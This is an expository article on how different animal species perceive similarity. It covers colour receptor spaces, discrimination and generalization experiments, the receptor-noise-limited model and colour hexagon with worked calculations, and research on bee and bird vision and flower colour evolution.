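# How different animal species perceive similarity: colour, echo, electric sense, smell and object categories

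## What a perceptual similarity space is and how it is measured in animals

Perceptual similarity is how alike two stimuli are to a given animal. It differs between species because their sense organs pick up different things and their brains process them differently, so two objects that one species confuses can be plainly different to another. Biologists and psychologists describe these differences with a similarity space, an arrangement of stimuli in which the distance between two of them represents how different they are to the animal. Similarity spaces quantify the *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a species perceives and acts in it. They also bear on the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that creatures have innate standards of similarity. Researchers have built similarity spaces for colour, gloss, vowels, timbre and odour, and *Geometrical structure of perceptual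 color space* treats the number of dimensions and the geometry as fundamental properties of all of them.

A tiger's coat looks orange to humans but probably not to deer, the main prey it ambushes in green forest. Deer are dichromats, meaning their colour vision rests on two receptor types, while most people are trichromats, with three. In *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2019) point out that the dichromatic vision of most mammals does not reliably separate orange from green, so a tiger should look green to a deer. In their experiment, human volunteers searched for single-coloured targets in forest and desert scenes, some in full colour and some altered to imitate red–green colour blindness. The researchers then estimated a search time for every colour they had not tested. In the forest, the best-hidden colours took about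 0.77 seconds to find in full colour and about 0.95 seconds in the altered scenes.

No deer took part, and a person looking at an altered picture lacks the lifetime of practice that a born dichromat has. *A Review of Cervidae Visual Ecology* also cites contrary evidence that dichromatic primates, including humans, are better than trichromats at finding camouflaged targets by their texture. How similar a tiger and a thicket look to a deer still has to be measured in deer.

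Cases like this are relevant to a dispute about where similarity comes from. According to the local-tuning view, selection fits a species' similarity space to its own tasks and habitat. According to the shared-kinds view, species with different senses converge on the same groupings because the world is divided that way. The tiger case does not settle the dispute. People and deer probably sort orange and green differently, yet a deer would surely benefit from seeing tigers better, and Fennell and colleagues leave open why the tiger's prey never became trichromats. Selection can only work on the variation a lineage happens to have, so the mismatch does not refute local tuning, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that each species ends up with the similarity space that would serve it best.

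### From receptors to colours

The path from stimulus to perceived similarity is easiest to trace in colour vision. The first stage is the receptor space, where a stimulus's position depends on how strongly it excites each type of sensory receptor, before the brain processes the signals.

A photoreceptor contains an opsin, a light-sensitive protein whose form determines which wavelengths the cell responds to best. Chittka and Brockmann (2005), in *Perception Space*, describe the cell as a simple counter of light quanta. Its response depends only on how many photons it absorbs, whatever their wavelength. Suppose a receptor absorbs half of the photons that reach it at 540 nanometres and a tenth of those at 620. A hundred photons at 540 and five hundred at 620 each lead to fifty absorptions, so a dim green light and a bright orange-red one produce the same signal. An animal with just this type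 of receptor could only rank lights by how strongly they excite the receptor.

A second receptor type with a different sensitivity curve makes the two lights distinguishable. If it absorbs a tenth of the photons at 540 nm and four tenths at 620 nm, it absorbs ten photons from the first light and two hundred from the second, so comparing the responses of the two receptor types separates the lights. Nervous systems make this comparison in opponent channels, neural signals that subtract one receptor type's response from another's.

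An animal with *n* receptor types can have *n* − 1 independent opponent channels. Three receptor responses, f₁, f₂ and f₃, give three differences, but one of them follows from the other two: f₁ − f₃ = (f₁ − f₂) + (f₂ − f₃). The differences leave out overall intensity. If the responses are logarithmic, doubling the light adds the same amount to each, so the differences don't change. Clark, Santer and Brebner (2017), in *A generalized equation for the calculation of receptor noise limited colour distances*, build this into their algebra by requiring the weights in each opponent channel to sum to zero. Because colour space has one fewer dimension than the number of receptor types, a dichromat's colours lie along a line and a trichromat's on a plane. The colours of a tetrachromat, which has four receptor types, fill a solid that researchers usually draw as a tetrahedron.

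The number of receptor types limits how many dimensions an animal's colour space can have, and many animals have fewer than the limit allows. The butterfly *Graphium sarpedon* has fifteen types, the most known when Clark and colleagues wrote. Its relative *Papilio xuthus* has eight but behaves as a tetrachromat when it forages. The number of dimensions also doesn't show how the neurons are wired. Physiologists have found at least seven kinds of opponent neuron in the bee's optic lobes, but two opponent channels are enough to explain which colours bees tell apart, and according to Chittka and Brockmann almost any two kinds would work.

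Because the space has so few dimensions, many physically different lights fall on the same point in it, and an animal cannot tell them apart. Such lights are called metamers. Honeybees, which have receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green, cannot distinguish a mixture of light at 590 and 440 nanometres from pure light at 490. Ultraviolet at 350 mixed in the right proportion with light at 490 is colourless to them, the equivalent of white. Ultraviolet mixed with green gives them something like purple, a colour that matches no single wavelength. Hearing works differently. The inner ear spreads frequencies along a membrane, where thousands of receptor cells each respond at their own place, so a listener can pick out the notes of a chord and does not mistake 400 and 800 hertz sounding together for 600.

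Two surfaces can be metamers for one species, looking identical despite reflecting different spectra, and look plainly different to another. Finding such pairs requires the full spectrum of reflected light, as Hogan and Stoddard (2024) note in *Hyperspectral imaging in animal coloration research*, because an ordinary colour photograph records only a few channels and may miss the difference.

Stimuli that coincide in receptor space must also coincide in similarity space, because the brain receives no other information from that sense. But an animal may perceive stimuli as nearly the same even when they are far apart in receptor space, because later stages of processing discard and reweight the signals. A list of opsins therefore cannot replace a behavioural experiment.

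### Telling two stimuli apart

In conditioned discrimination, a researcher rewards an animal for choosing one stimulus, then tests which alternatives it can reject. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Karl von Frisch fed honeybees sugar water on a coloured card. He removed the sugar and placed the card among grey cards, using thirty shades at first and later fifteen. A bee with no colour vision would have confused the coloured card with whichever grey matched its brightness, but von Frisch's bees kept choosing the coloured card. Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, credit this line of work with the first convincing proof of colour vision in a non-human animal.

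Later researchers replaced cards with pure lights, which they could control more closely. Karl Daumer established many of the bee's metamers by mixing two wavelengths until bees no longer distinguished the mixture from a third light or from white. Otto von Helversen then trained individual bees to lit discs and measured the smallest change in wavelength they noticed. With 70 per cent correct choices as the criterion, bees detected changes as small as 4.5 nanometres near 400 and 500 nanometres. The sensitivity curves of neighbouring receptors are steepest in those regions, so a small shift in wavelength changes the balance between the receptors most.

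*Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* (Green, Guevara and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from single wavelengths to the interior of colour space. The study tested the triggerfish *Rhinecanthus aculeatus*, a trichromat, with printed sheets of dots like the Ishihara plates used to test people for colour blindness. All but one of the dots on each sheet were the same colour, and the dots varied in brightness so that the fish could not use brightness to find the odd one. A piece of squid lay under the odd dot, and the fish succeeded if it pecked that dot within thirty seconds. To check that smell was not guiding the fish, the researchers also ran trials with food under a random dot, and the fish found it in 3 of 48. For each fish, they fitted an S-shaped curve to success against the size of the colour difference, and defined the threshold as the difference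 at which the fish succeeded half the time.

Setting the threshold at half is a convention. Von Helversen used 70 per cent, and other work on bees often uses 75, so thresholds from different laboratories need converting before species can be compared. The threshold also depends on how the animal decides. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues treat the bee as judging whether a stimulus differs enough from its memory of the rewarded one. How large a difference it requires depends on training, motivation and the penalty for a mistake. Requiring a larger difference reduces false alarms and raises the threshold, with no change in the receptors. The group warns in particular about long training that punishes wrong choices with bitter quinine. Bees may then start to use any cue that helps, such as a slight difference in brightness, and the experimenter will overestimate how finely they discriminate colours.

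Samples in this field are small because training is slow. The triggerfish study had nine fish in one experiment and six in the other, with one fish in both. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues plot a model's prediction of honeybee spectral sensitivity against behavioural measurements from two bees. Animals vary from one another and from day to day.

### Generalization, confusion and maps

A threshold is the smallest difference between two stimuli that an animal can detect. It does not measure how similar two clearly different stimuli seem to the animal. To measure that, researchers use generalization, which is responding to a new stimulus as to a trained one. They teach the animal that one stimulus brings food, then present others without food and record how often it responds to each. The more the animal responds to a new stimulus, the more similar researchers take that stimulus to be to the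 trained one.

Fernando Guerrieri and colleagues, whose work Chittka and Brockmann discuss, measured how similar honeybees find sixteen odours. They trained bees to associate one odour with sugar, tested them on the other fifteen, and repeated this for each odour. For some pairs, bees that had learned odour B responded strongly to odour A, while bees that had learned A responded less to B. Distance in a similarity space is the same in both directions, so no arrangement of points can reproduce this asymmetry, and a researcher who wants a map has to average the two responses.

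An animal may respond to a new stimulus as it did to the old one because it cannot tell them apart, or because it notices the difference but treats it as unimportant, as a foraging bee might with two shades of yellow. Unlike a discrimination test, a generalization test does not separate these possibilities. It measures what the animal treats as equivalent in that situation, which may differ from what it can perceive.

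Training also changes the results. Dyer and Chittka reported in 2004 that bumblebees make fine colour discriminations only after training that pits a rewarded colour against an unrewarded one, and Green and colleagues cite this work as one reason why thresholds may shift with learning. In honeybees, learning alters activity patterns in the antennal lobe, the first centre for smell in the insect brain. Chittka and Brockmann infer that perceptual spaces might differ between individuals of the same species depending on their experience. All the methods described so far require trained animals, so their results may partly reflect the training.

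Matching-to-sample yields a fuller table of similarities with fewer separate trainings. The animal sees a sample, then picks the matching stimulus from two or more alternatives, over many trials and many samples. If it often mistakes B for A and seldom mistakes C for A, then B is nearer to A in its similarity space. Counting the confusions for each pair fills in the table, which is hard to read once it has more than a few rows.

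Multidimensional scaling turns a table of dissimilarities between stimuli into a map with few dimensions. A computer places one point for each stimulus and shifts the points until the distances between them match the dissimilarities as well as possible. The remaining mismatch is called stress. If stimuli A and B differ by 1, B and C by 1, and A and C by 2, the three points fit on a line without any stress. If all three pairs differ by 1, the points form a triangle and need a plane. Four stimuli that all differ equally need three dimensions. Researchers therefore add dimensions one at a time until another hardly lowers the stress.

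The choice of distance measure also matters. Werner Backhaus and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling to the colour choices of honeybees and used the city-block metric, which adds the separations along the two axes. Two colours that lie 3 apart on one axis and 4 apart on the other are then 7 apart, rather than the 5 given by straight-line distance. Rotating a map does not change its straight-line distances, so the axes of a straight-line map have no meaning of their own. Rotation does change city-block distances, so the city-block metric singles out a particular pair of axes. The axes that Backhaus and colleagues obtained agreed well with two types of opponent neuron from the bee brain. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues are cautious about such interpretations because it is difficult, in people as in bees, to deduce neural mechanisms from choices alone.

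### Distances computed from the eye

For most species, nobody has run any of these experiments, so many researchers calculate similarity from the properties of the eye. They usually use the receptor-noise-limited model, which Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio published in 1998. This formula uses the responses and noise of an animal's receptors to predict whether the animal can tell two colours apart.

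The calculation starts with the light that reaches the eye from a coloured surface. For each receptor type one multiplies that light by the receptor's sensitivity, wavelength by wavelength, adds up the products, and divides by the same sum for the background. The division stands for the eye's adaptation to its surroundings. In the common version of the model one then takes the logarithm. Subtracting the results for two colours gives a contrast Δf for each receptor type. Each type also has a noise level *e*, the standard deviation of its signal. For three receptor types the distance ΔS between the two colours follows from

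(ΔS)² = [ e₃²(Δf₁ − Δf₂)² + e₂²(Δf₁ − Δf₃)² + e₁²(Δf₂ − Δf₃)² ] / [ (e₁e₂)² + (e₁e₃)² + (e₂e₃)² ]

Suppose the noise is 0.1 in each receptor type and the log contrasts are 0.2, 0 and 0, so that the first type absorbs about 22 per cent more light from one colour than from the other and the other types absorb the same from both. In the numerator, the first two terms are each 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 and the third is zero, so the sum is 0.0008. The denominator is 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003. The ratio is 2.67, and its square root gives ΔS ≈ 1.63. The threshold is a distance of 1, so the animal should be able to tell these colours apart, though not by a wide margin. If the noise in every receptor type doubles, the distance halves to 0.82 and the animal should no longer be able to distinguish them.

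The formula does not measure differences in brightness. If all three contrasts in the example were 0.2, the second colour would be only a brighter version of the first, so every difference in the numerator would be zero and so would the distance. The formula can also give different distances for different species. For an animal with only the second and third receptor types, the original pair has contrasts of 0 and 0, so the distance is 0. The two colours are metamers for that animal, although a trichromat can tell them apart.

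Clark and colleagues extended the formula to any number of receptor types. One divides (Δfᵢ − Δfⱼ)² by eᵢ²eⱼ² for each pair of types, adds up the results, and divides the total by the sum of 1/eᵢ² over all types. They also identify this measure as the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far apart two observations are in standard deviations of the noise. The formula doesn't specify opponent channels, because any set that ignores pure changes of intensity gives the same distance.

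That convenience rests on the assumption that only noise in the receptors, and nothing later in the nervous system, limits discrimination. Backhaus's model of the honeybee puts the limiting noise in the opponent channels instead. Both models describe the bee's behaviour well, so a good fit to behaviour does not show where the noise arises. Recordings from bee photoreceptors support Vorobyev and Osorio's model, because they showed more receptor noise than Backhaus and his colleague Randolf Menzel had assumed.

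The triggerfish experiment tested the model, which predicts a threshold of 1 everywhere in colour space. Green and colleagues measured thresholds between 0.69 and 5.79 in 21 directions from five starting colours, and in one further direction no fish succeeded half the time. The thresholds matched the model best near grey, where the means ranged from 0.7 to 2.9, and less well for strong colours. Starting from a strong green, the fish needed a step of 5.8 to notice a still stronger green but only 2.2 to notice a paler one. In three of the four coloured sets, they were also more sensitive to changes in hue than in saturation.

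Changing the assumed receptor noise did not bring the thresholds into line with the prediction. Nobody has measured receptor noise directly in this fish, so Green and colleagues first used a customary value of 0.05 for a single receptor cell. Thresholds still ranged from 0.41 to 2.92 when they doubled it, and from 0.80 to 3.03 when they raised the noise only in the short-wavelength receptors. The model has worked well for faint colours on grey backgrounds in bees, butterflies, birds, reptiles and fish, and is best trusted under those conditions.

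Researchers often use receptor measurements from one species to model the vision of another. The noise of a receptor type is v/√η, where *v* is the noise of a single cell and *η* is the relative number of such cells, because a larger population averages out more of the noise. *The jumping spider Saitis barbipes lacks a red photoreceptor* reports that the honeybee was the only invertebrate in which anyone had measured the single-cell value, and applies the bee's 0.074 to a spider. Soler and Avilés (2010), in *Sibling Competition and Conspicuousness of Nestling Gapes in Altricial Birds*, modelled the vision of 21 bird species with the receptor sensitivities of two, the blue tit and the peafowl. They had information on the type of vision for 7 of the 21 and assigned the others by family, because no bird family was known to contain both types. They reran their calculations under both assumptions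 to see how much the choice mattered. Such estimates may be good enough for differences between distantly related animals. They are weak evidence for claims about fine tuning, because two species given the same receptor values have the same similarity space by construction.

Large colour distances are also difficult to interpret. Santiago, Green and colleagues (2020) note in *Does conspicuousness scale linearly with colour distance?* that Vorobyev and Osorio designed their formula to determine when two similar colours begin to look different. Ecologists nonetheless often take a ΔS of 10 to mean a difference twice as great as a ΔS of 5. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues object that researchers usually don't define what behaviour a "perceptual difference" of that size corresponds to, and that the difference may not increase in proportion to the number of thresholds.

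Evidence from people, who can report what they see, supports the objection. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* finds that Euclidean geometry holds for threshold-sized steps around any given colour. It also cites studies in which judgements of large differences break that geometry. For example, a colour halfway between two others need not look equally similar to both. One proposed solution treats a large difference as the sum of many threshold-sized steps along a path through a curved space. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* casts doubt on this solution, because if category boundaries affect large differences more than small ones, a large difference is more than a sum of small steps. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* states that colour space still has no generally accepted perceptual metric,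 even for humans. For the same reason, generalization and matching tests remain necessary for animals.

### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis compares species by comparing their tables of similarities, so it can be used even when their eyes and brains differ and no cell in one corresponds to a known cell in the other. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe its core as a matrix of the distances between the response patterns that a set of stimuli evokes. Such a matrix has the same form whether it comes from a brain, behaviour or a computer model.

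Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, used the method on 96 colour photographs of isolated objects, including faces and bodies. They measured activity patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that responds to objects, using brain scans of four people and recordings of single cells in two monkeys. For each of the 4,560 pairs of photographs, they correlated the two activity patterns and subtracted the correlation from 1, so that identical patterns had a dissimilarity of 0 and unrelated ones a dissimilarity of 1. This gave one table for the human brains and one for the monkey brains. A third table came from the judgements of sixteen other people, who dragged the photographs around a screen to put similar things close together. The researchers then correlated the tables.

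People tended to judge objects as similar when the objects produced similar patterns in the human cortex, with a correlation of 0.39 over all pairs. However, the human and monkey brain tables resembled each other more than either resembled people's judgements. People gave extra weight to the divisions between humans and other animals and between natural and man-made things. A claim that two species share a similarity space therefore needs to specify whether it concerns a brain region or behaviour. The monkeys made no judgements, so the behaviour of the two species could not be compared.

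The method has its own sources of error. A scanner averages the activity of many neurons in each small block of tissue and an electrode reaches only a few cells, so both capture only part of what the region does. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that the most common way of estimating activity patterns adds structure to the similarity table that does not come from the brain, especially with scanner data. This could make two brains that went through similar procedures look more alike than they are. Because they had only two monkeys, Mur and colleagues could not run one of the significance tests they had used on the human data.

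In all of these methods, the experimenter also chooses the stimuli. In the triggerfish study, the printer could not produce colours far enough from one of the blues, so the threshold in that direction is known only to be above 4.6. The choice matters more when the question is whether species form the same groups. Photographs of faces, hands, carrots and road signs can show whether monkeys and people group those things alike, but the results would not show a grouping that matters to monkeys and had not occurred to the researchers.

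## Bees and the colours of flowers

The honeybee's ultraviolet, blue and green receptors respond best to light at about 344, 436 and 544 nanometres. Unlike people, bees can see ultraviolet but have no receptor for red. According to Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues, Daumer inferred the three receptor types from his mixing experiments, and later recordings from single cells showed that their peaks fell within the ranges he had identified.

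Daumer's mixtures also show that a bee's hues form a circle, as a person's do. People see purple when light from both ends of their visible spectrum arrives together, and this purple joins the two ends into a circle. For bees, a mixture of ultraviolet and green joins the ends in the same way. Ultraviolet and blue-green lie on opposite sides of the bee's circle, and a mixture of the two looks white to a bee. A petal that absorbs ultraviolet and reflects all other light therefore looks white to a person but blue-green to a bee.

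Raine and Chittka (2007), in *The Adaptive Significance of Sensory Bias in a Foraging Context*, calculated what colour the flowers of 63 plant species from around Würzburg, Germany, should appear to bees, and grouped the species by that colour. White clover, elder and white dead-nettle were all in the blue-green group. Oilseed rape and bird's-foot trefoil are both yellow to people, but bees should see the trefoil as green and the rape as a mixture of ultraviolet and green. The common poppy, which is red to people, is in the ultraviolet group.

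Bees see these colour differences only at close range. In a two-armed maze, honeybees could find a disc by its hue only when it spanned at least 15 degrees of their visual field, or 59 facets of the compound eye. If the disc also differed from its background in how strongly it stimulated the green receptors, 5 degrees and 7 facets were enough. Every facet has six green receptors, but only 44 per cent of facets have all three receptor types, and the brain probably pools colour signals over many facets to reduce noise. Van der Kooi and Spaethe (2025), in *Flower colour contrast, 'spectral purity' and a red herring*, estimate that a honeybee can see a flower 5 centimetres across from 50 centimetres away, but can see its colour only from within 19 centimetres. Between those distances the bee sees the flower only through its green receptors, so two flowers of quite different hue may look the same.

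### The colour hexagon

Many researchers compare flowers in the colour hexagon, a diagram introduced by Chittka (1992), in *The colour hexagon*. The calculation starts with the light each receptor type absorbs from the petal, divided by what it absorbs from the background, usually green leaves. This gives a relative catch P. The receptor's excitation is then

E = P / (P + 1)

The background has P = 1 and so an excitation of 0.5 in every receptor type. As the light gets brighter, E approaches 1 but never reaches it, which imitates the way a real receptor saturates. Chittka plotted the three excitations along axes 120 degrees apart. Blue excitation moves the point straight up, green moves it down and to the right, and ultraviolet moves it down and to the left. Adding the three movements gives the position:

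x = (√3/2)(E_G − E_UV)

y = E_B − ½(E_UV + E_G)

Equal excitations cancel, so the background and anything else colourless to the bee lie at the centre. Suppose a petal excites the ultraviolet receptor to 0.2, the blue to 0.8 and the green to 0.4. Compared with the leaves, it sends the ultraviolet receptor a quarter as much light, the blue receptor four times as much and the green receptor two thirds as much. Then x = 0.866 × 0.2 ≈ 0.17 and y = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The point is about 0.53 from the centre, where the corners are at a distance of 1, and 19 degrees from the blue corner, on the side towards blue-green. Researchers usually divide the hexagon into six 60-degree sectors, each centred on a corner, and call the one containing this petal bee-blue. *Different effects of reward value and saliency during bumblebee visual search* reports that bees easily distinguish colours more than 0.1 apart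 without special training, so they should easily tell the petal from the leaves at close range.

Chittka showed that the output of any opponent channel whose weights add up to zero can be read from the hexagon, so the hexagon does not depend on a particular set of opponent neurons. Backhaus's rival model requires two specific kinds of opponent neuron. In *Flower colour as advertisement*, Chittka and Kevan (2005) object that physiologists had found only one of the two frequently. They also point out that the behavioural data behind the model came from a small blue-green region of the bee's colour space.

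The hexagon has its own weakness, caused by the saturating formula. If the light from the petal doubles while the leaves stay the same, the point moves to about (0.21, 0.44), slightly nearer the centre. With still more light, all three excitations approach 1 and the petal should fade towards colourless. The model therefore predicts that bees will have more trouble with some very bright colours. Experiments with bright and dim discs did not support this, and the receptor-noise-limited model, which uses logarithms, fitted the results better. The hexagon also failed to predict accurately how sensitive bees are to lights of different wavelengths, though it roughly fitted discrimination tests on several bee species.

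Researchers now disagree about spectral purity, a quantity that many of them calculate from the hexagon. It adapts the human idea of saturation, by which pink is less saturated than red. Klaus Lunau defined it for bees as a/(a + b), where *a* is the distance from the centre to the flower's colour and *b* is the remaining distance to the boundary formed by lights of a single wavelength. If the bee-blue petal, which is 0.53 from the centre, lay 0.2 short of the boundary, its purity would be 0.53/0.73, or about 0.73.

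Van der Kooi and Spaethe argue that there is no good behavioural evidence that insects perceive purity as a separate attribute of colour. In more than 700 flower spectra, they found correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between purity and contrast with the background, so a bee that appears to prefer pure colours may simply prefer conspicuous ones. They also say there is no evidence for the part of the bee colour space boundary that joins the ultraviolet end of the spectrum to the long-wavelength end. This objection seems too strong, because bees see a purple when light from the two ends is mixed, and Chittka and Kevan calculate that part of the boundary from such mixtures.

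Lunau and Adrian Dyer defended purity by reanalysing older experiments that recorded whether bees touched small coloured marks with their antennae. Van der Kooi and Spaethe reply that the marks measured only 2 by 4 millimetres, so the bees may have responded to brightness. They propose testing bees with colours that have similar hue and similar contrast with the background but differ in purity. In the hexagon, however, hue is a direction and contrast is a distance, so two colours that match exactly in both lie at the same point and must have the same purity. It is therefore doubtful that purity is an independent dimension of the bee's similarity space, though it may still be useful for describing petals.

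### Whether eyes followed flowers or flowers followed eyes

Petals often absorb most light on one side of a certain wavelength and reflect most of it on the other, so their spectra contain steep steps. Chittka and Menzel (1992), in *The evolutionary adaptation of flower colours and the insect pollinators' colour vision*, located these steps by eye in the spectra of 180 Israeli plants visited mostly by bees and their relatives. The steps clustered around 400, 500 and 600 nanometres. The first two clusters fall where honeybees are best at detecting changes in wavelength. Bees cannot use the steps near 600, but butterflies and beetles with a red receptor might.

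Chittka and Menzel then asked which receptors would be best for telling these flowers apart. They took a standard sensitivity curve, moved its peak from 300 to 600 nanometres, and calculated at each position how widely its responses to the 180 flowers varied, since a receptor that responds alike to every flower cannot distinguish them. The responses varied most with the peak at 340, 430 and 550 nanometres. In recordings from 40 species of bees and wasps with three receptor types, the peaks were at 330–350, 430–450 and 520–540 nanometres. The match does not come from the method alone, because the same calculation with 200 coloured glass filters and pieces of cardboard gave no comparable optima.

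Such a match would arise whether the eyes had adapted to the flowers or the flowers to the eyes. The similarity among the 40 species suggests that the flowers adapted to the eyes. The species live in different places and visit different flowers, and many wasps hunt other insects. If flowers had shaped the receptors, the peaks would probably differ with the species' way of life, but they hardly do. The simplest explanation is that bees and wasps inherited their receptors from a common ancestor. Dorin, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Ancient insect vision tuned for flight among rocks and plants*, take the arrangement to be older than flowering plants.

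Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from evidence about flowers. An analysis of more than 1,000 flower spectra showed that flowers use only part of the range of colours that bees can distinguish. Bee receptors are evenly spaced across the spectrum and overlap moderately, which makes them suitable for general use but not specialised for any one region. This is evidence against the local-tuning view for receptors. Later stages of processing may still differ between bee species, and the review leaves that question open.

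If the receptors are older than flowers, something else must have favoured them. Dorin and colleagues propose the rocks, leaves, bark and dead plants among which early insects flew. They measured 507 such samples across 2,400 kilometres of Australia and recorded where each spectrum changed by at least 5 per cent within 50 nanometres. They then combined the samples at random into 100,000 simulated backgrounds, in which these changes clustered at 429 and 531 nanometres. With a stricter threshold of 20 per cent, the two main clusters were at 404 and 513 nanometres for insect-pollinated flowers and at 439 and 606 for bird-pollinated flowers.

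The flower results support the idea that petals evolved to suit their pollinators' eyes, but the evidence that rocks and plants shaped the evolution of those eyes is weaker. The clusters for insect-pollinated flowers lie close to 400 and 500 nanometres, where bees discriminate best. The clusters for backgrounds are about 30 nanometres off, and the lower one is almost at the peak of the blue receptor. The role of flight is also uncertain. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues note in their 2014 review that bees steer and orient largely by motion and edges, for which they use only the green receptor. Early insects may have needed colour more for finding food or prey against a background than for flying.

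### The same flowers seen by bees and birds

If flowers have adapted to their pollinators, pollinators should be able to tell flower colours apart better than other animals can. Hempel de Ibarra, Holtze and colleagues (2022), in *The role of colour patterns for the recognition of flowers by bees*, cite calculations showing that bees distinguish flower colours better than primates do. Birds have also influenced flower colours. Burd, Stayton and colleagues (2014), in *Distinctive convergence in Australian floral colours*, modelled the flower colours of 80 Australian plant species that attract nectar-feeding birds. About half fell in one small, isolated region of bird colour space, where long wavelengths dominate.

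In *Birds Perceive More Intraspecific Color Variation in Bird-Pollinated Than Bee-Pollinated Flowers*, Whitney, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction that a pollinator that avoids oddly coloured flowers should reduce the variation it can see within a plant species. Bees and birds should therefore each see less variation in the species they pollinate than in those the other pollinates. The researchers picked flowers from 15 plants in each of 78 populations in Colorado, belonging to 38 species. For each of the 105 possible pairs per population, they calculated whether a bee or a hummingbird could tell the flowers apart.

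Contrary to the prediction, bees saw equal colour variation in bee-pollinated and bird-pollinated species, and birds saw more in the species they pollinate. All seven bird-pollinated species looked red to humans, so much of their variation may lie at long wavelengths that bees barely detect. Birds, which have four cone types, may notice unusual flowers and visit them anyway, in which case they would not select against those flowers.

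Averaged over all the species, bees could distinguish 8.6 per cent of pairs and birds 56.2 per cent. Part of this gap may come from the different models and thresholds used for bees and birds. For bees, Whitney and colleagues used the hexagon, with a threshold that bees can improve on after training with punishment. For birds, they used the receptor-noise-limited model, with the lowest threshold it allows. The comparison between bee flowers and bird flowers is more reliable, because each viewer's model is applied to both groups of flowers.

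### Innate preference and selection

Bees that have never seen a flower already prefer some colours. Preference differs from similarity, since a bee can favour violet over blue however alike the two look, but selection may change preferences more easily than receptors. Raine and Chittka tested colour preference in nine bumblebee colonies, raised in the dark from queens caught near Würzburg. They trained 101 workers to feed from colourless artificial flowers, then replaced these with eight violet and eight blue ones that contained no food. The two colours were about 0.3 apart in the colour hexagon, so the bees could easily distinguish them. The median bee's share of choices for violet ranged from 47.7 to 63.6 per cent across the colonies.

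The researchers then moved the colonies outdoors and weighed foragers as they left and returned. Colonies with a stronger preference for violet collected nectar faster (rank correlation 0.68, p = 0.045), and the colony with the strongest preference brought in about 41 per cent more than the one with the weakest. Body size, which also affects foraging, did not explain the pattern. The study included only nine colonies, and an earlier study of five colonies at the same site found a similar correlation that was not statistically significant.

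Raine and Chittka attribute the result to nectar, because violet species near Würzburg produced on average 2.3 times as much sugar as blue ones. But in their table of nectar measurements, this average depends on a single plant. Himalayan balsam, which was introduced to Europe, produced 11,312 micrograms of sugar per flower in a day, while none of the other 13 violet species produced more than 1,537. Without the balsam, the violet average falls from about 1,220 to about 450 micrograms, below the 535 for blue flowers. The correlation between preference and foraging is unaffected, but it is less clear why preferring violet should have helped the bees, and a recently introduced plant cannot explain why the preference evolved.

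Flowers and bees have coevolved only if each has changed in response to the other. *Multispectral images of flowers reveal the adaptive significance of using long-wavelength-sensitive receptors* considers it likely that flower colours and bee vision coevolved, but notes that the basic plan of the insect optic lobes is much older than flowering plants. Hempel de Ibarra, Holtze and colleagues find "little evidence" of coevolution in colour signals. Bee colour vision is general and conserved, and some plants gain visits by sharing a colour with their neighbours, although one might expect their colours to diverge.

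Even in plants, colour evolution driven by pollinators is hard to observe as it happens. Trunschke, Lunau and colleagues (2021), in *Flower Color Evolution and the Evidence of Pollinator-Mediated Selection*, found only 18 studies that measured selection on gradual colour variation within plant populations. Six used the most direct test, in which researchers pollinate some plants by hand so that pollinators' choices no longer affect seed production. If colour still predicts how many seeds these plants make, something other than pollinators is responsible. In the orchid *Anacamptis morio*, pollinators accounted for all the selection for brighter flowers with more contrast. In the iris *Iris atropurpurea*, selection for more pigment appeared in one year even among hand-pollinated plants. Selection that is weak today was not necessarily weak in the past. In the Colorado populations, bees could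 tell apart fewer than one pair of flowers in ten, which leaves little variation for bees to select on.

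## Birds, the fourth cone and ultraviolet plumage

Most birds that are active by day see colour with four types of cone, the photoreceptors vertebrates use for colour vision. Three respond best to blue, green and red light, and the fourth to violet or ultraviolet. Early vertebrates probably had all four, and among the major living branches only mammals lack the full set. Birds' colour receptors, like those of bees, are therefore older than the flowers they help birds and bees find. Birds also have double cones, pairs of cells pressed together, which commonly make up 40 to 50 per cent of their cones. *Beyond SWS1 Cones* (Zueva, Tsytsarev and colleagues, 2026) associates these mainly with brightness and motion, and researchers leave them out of colour calculations.

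In a bird's single cones, light passes through an oil droplet before it reaches the opsin. The droplet in the fourth cone is transparent, but those in the blue, green and red cones contain carotenoids, pigments birds get from food, and absorb nearly all light below a certain wavelength. This removes much of each cone's overlap with its neighbour on the short-wavelength side. Receptors that overlap heavily give similar signals for most lights, so the difference between them is easily lost in noise. The pigmented droplets make that difference larger but reduce sensitivity somewhat in dim light.

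Bird species fall into two groups by the wavelength at which their fourth cone is most sensitive. This peak lies above 400 nanometres in violet-sensitive species such as the chicken, and below 380 in ultraviolet-sensitive species such as the zebra finch. Toomey, Lind and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary shifts in photoreceptor spectral tuning unlock the full adaptive potential*, report that lineages have switched between the two at least 14 times, and that changing a single amino acid in the opsin can be enough to cause a switch.

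The switch from violet to ultraviolet would leave a gap in the spectrum if the blue cone's peak stayed where it was. The blue cone is best placed halfway between the fourth cone and the green cone, which peaks at 540 nanometres. That midpoint is 475 nanometres when the fourth cone peaks at 410, and about 452 when it peaks at 365. Toomey and colleagues found that blue cones lie very close to the midpoint, on average 3.6 nanometres short of it in violet-sensitive species. Birds shift the blue cone's peak mostly by changing the carotenoid derivative in its droplet. One derivative absorbs most at 402 nanometres and another at 380. This adjustment keeps the four cones evenly spaced, which helps birds tell colours apart in general. Toomey and colleagues consider the selection pressures behind the switch poorly understood, so the split between violet-sensitive and ultraviolet-sensitive species is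 not yet good evidence that each species' eyes fit its own habitat.

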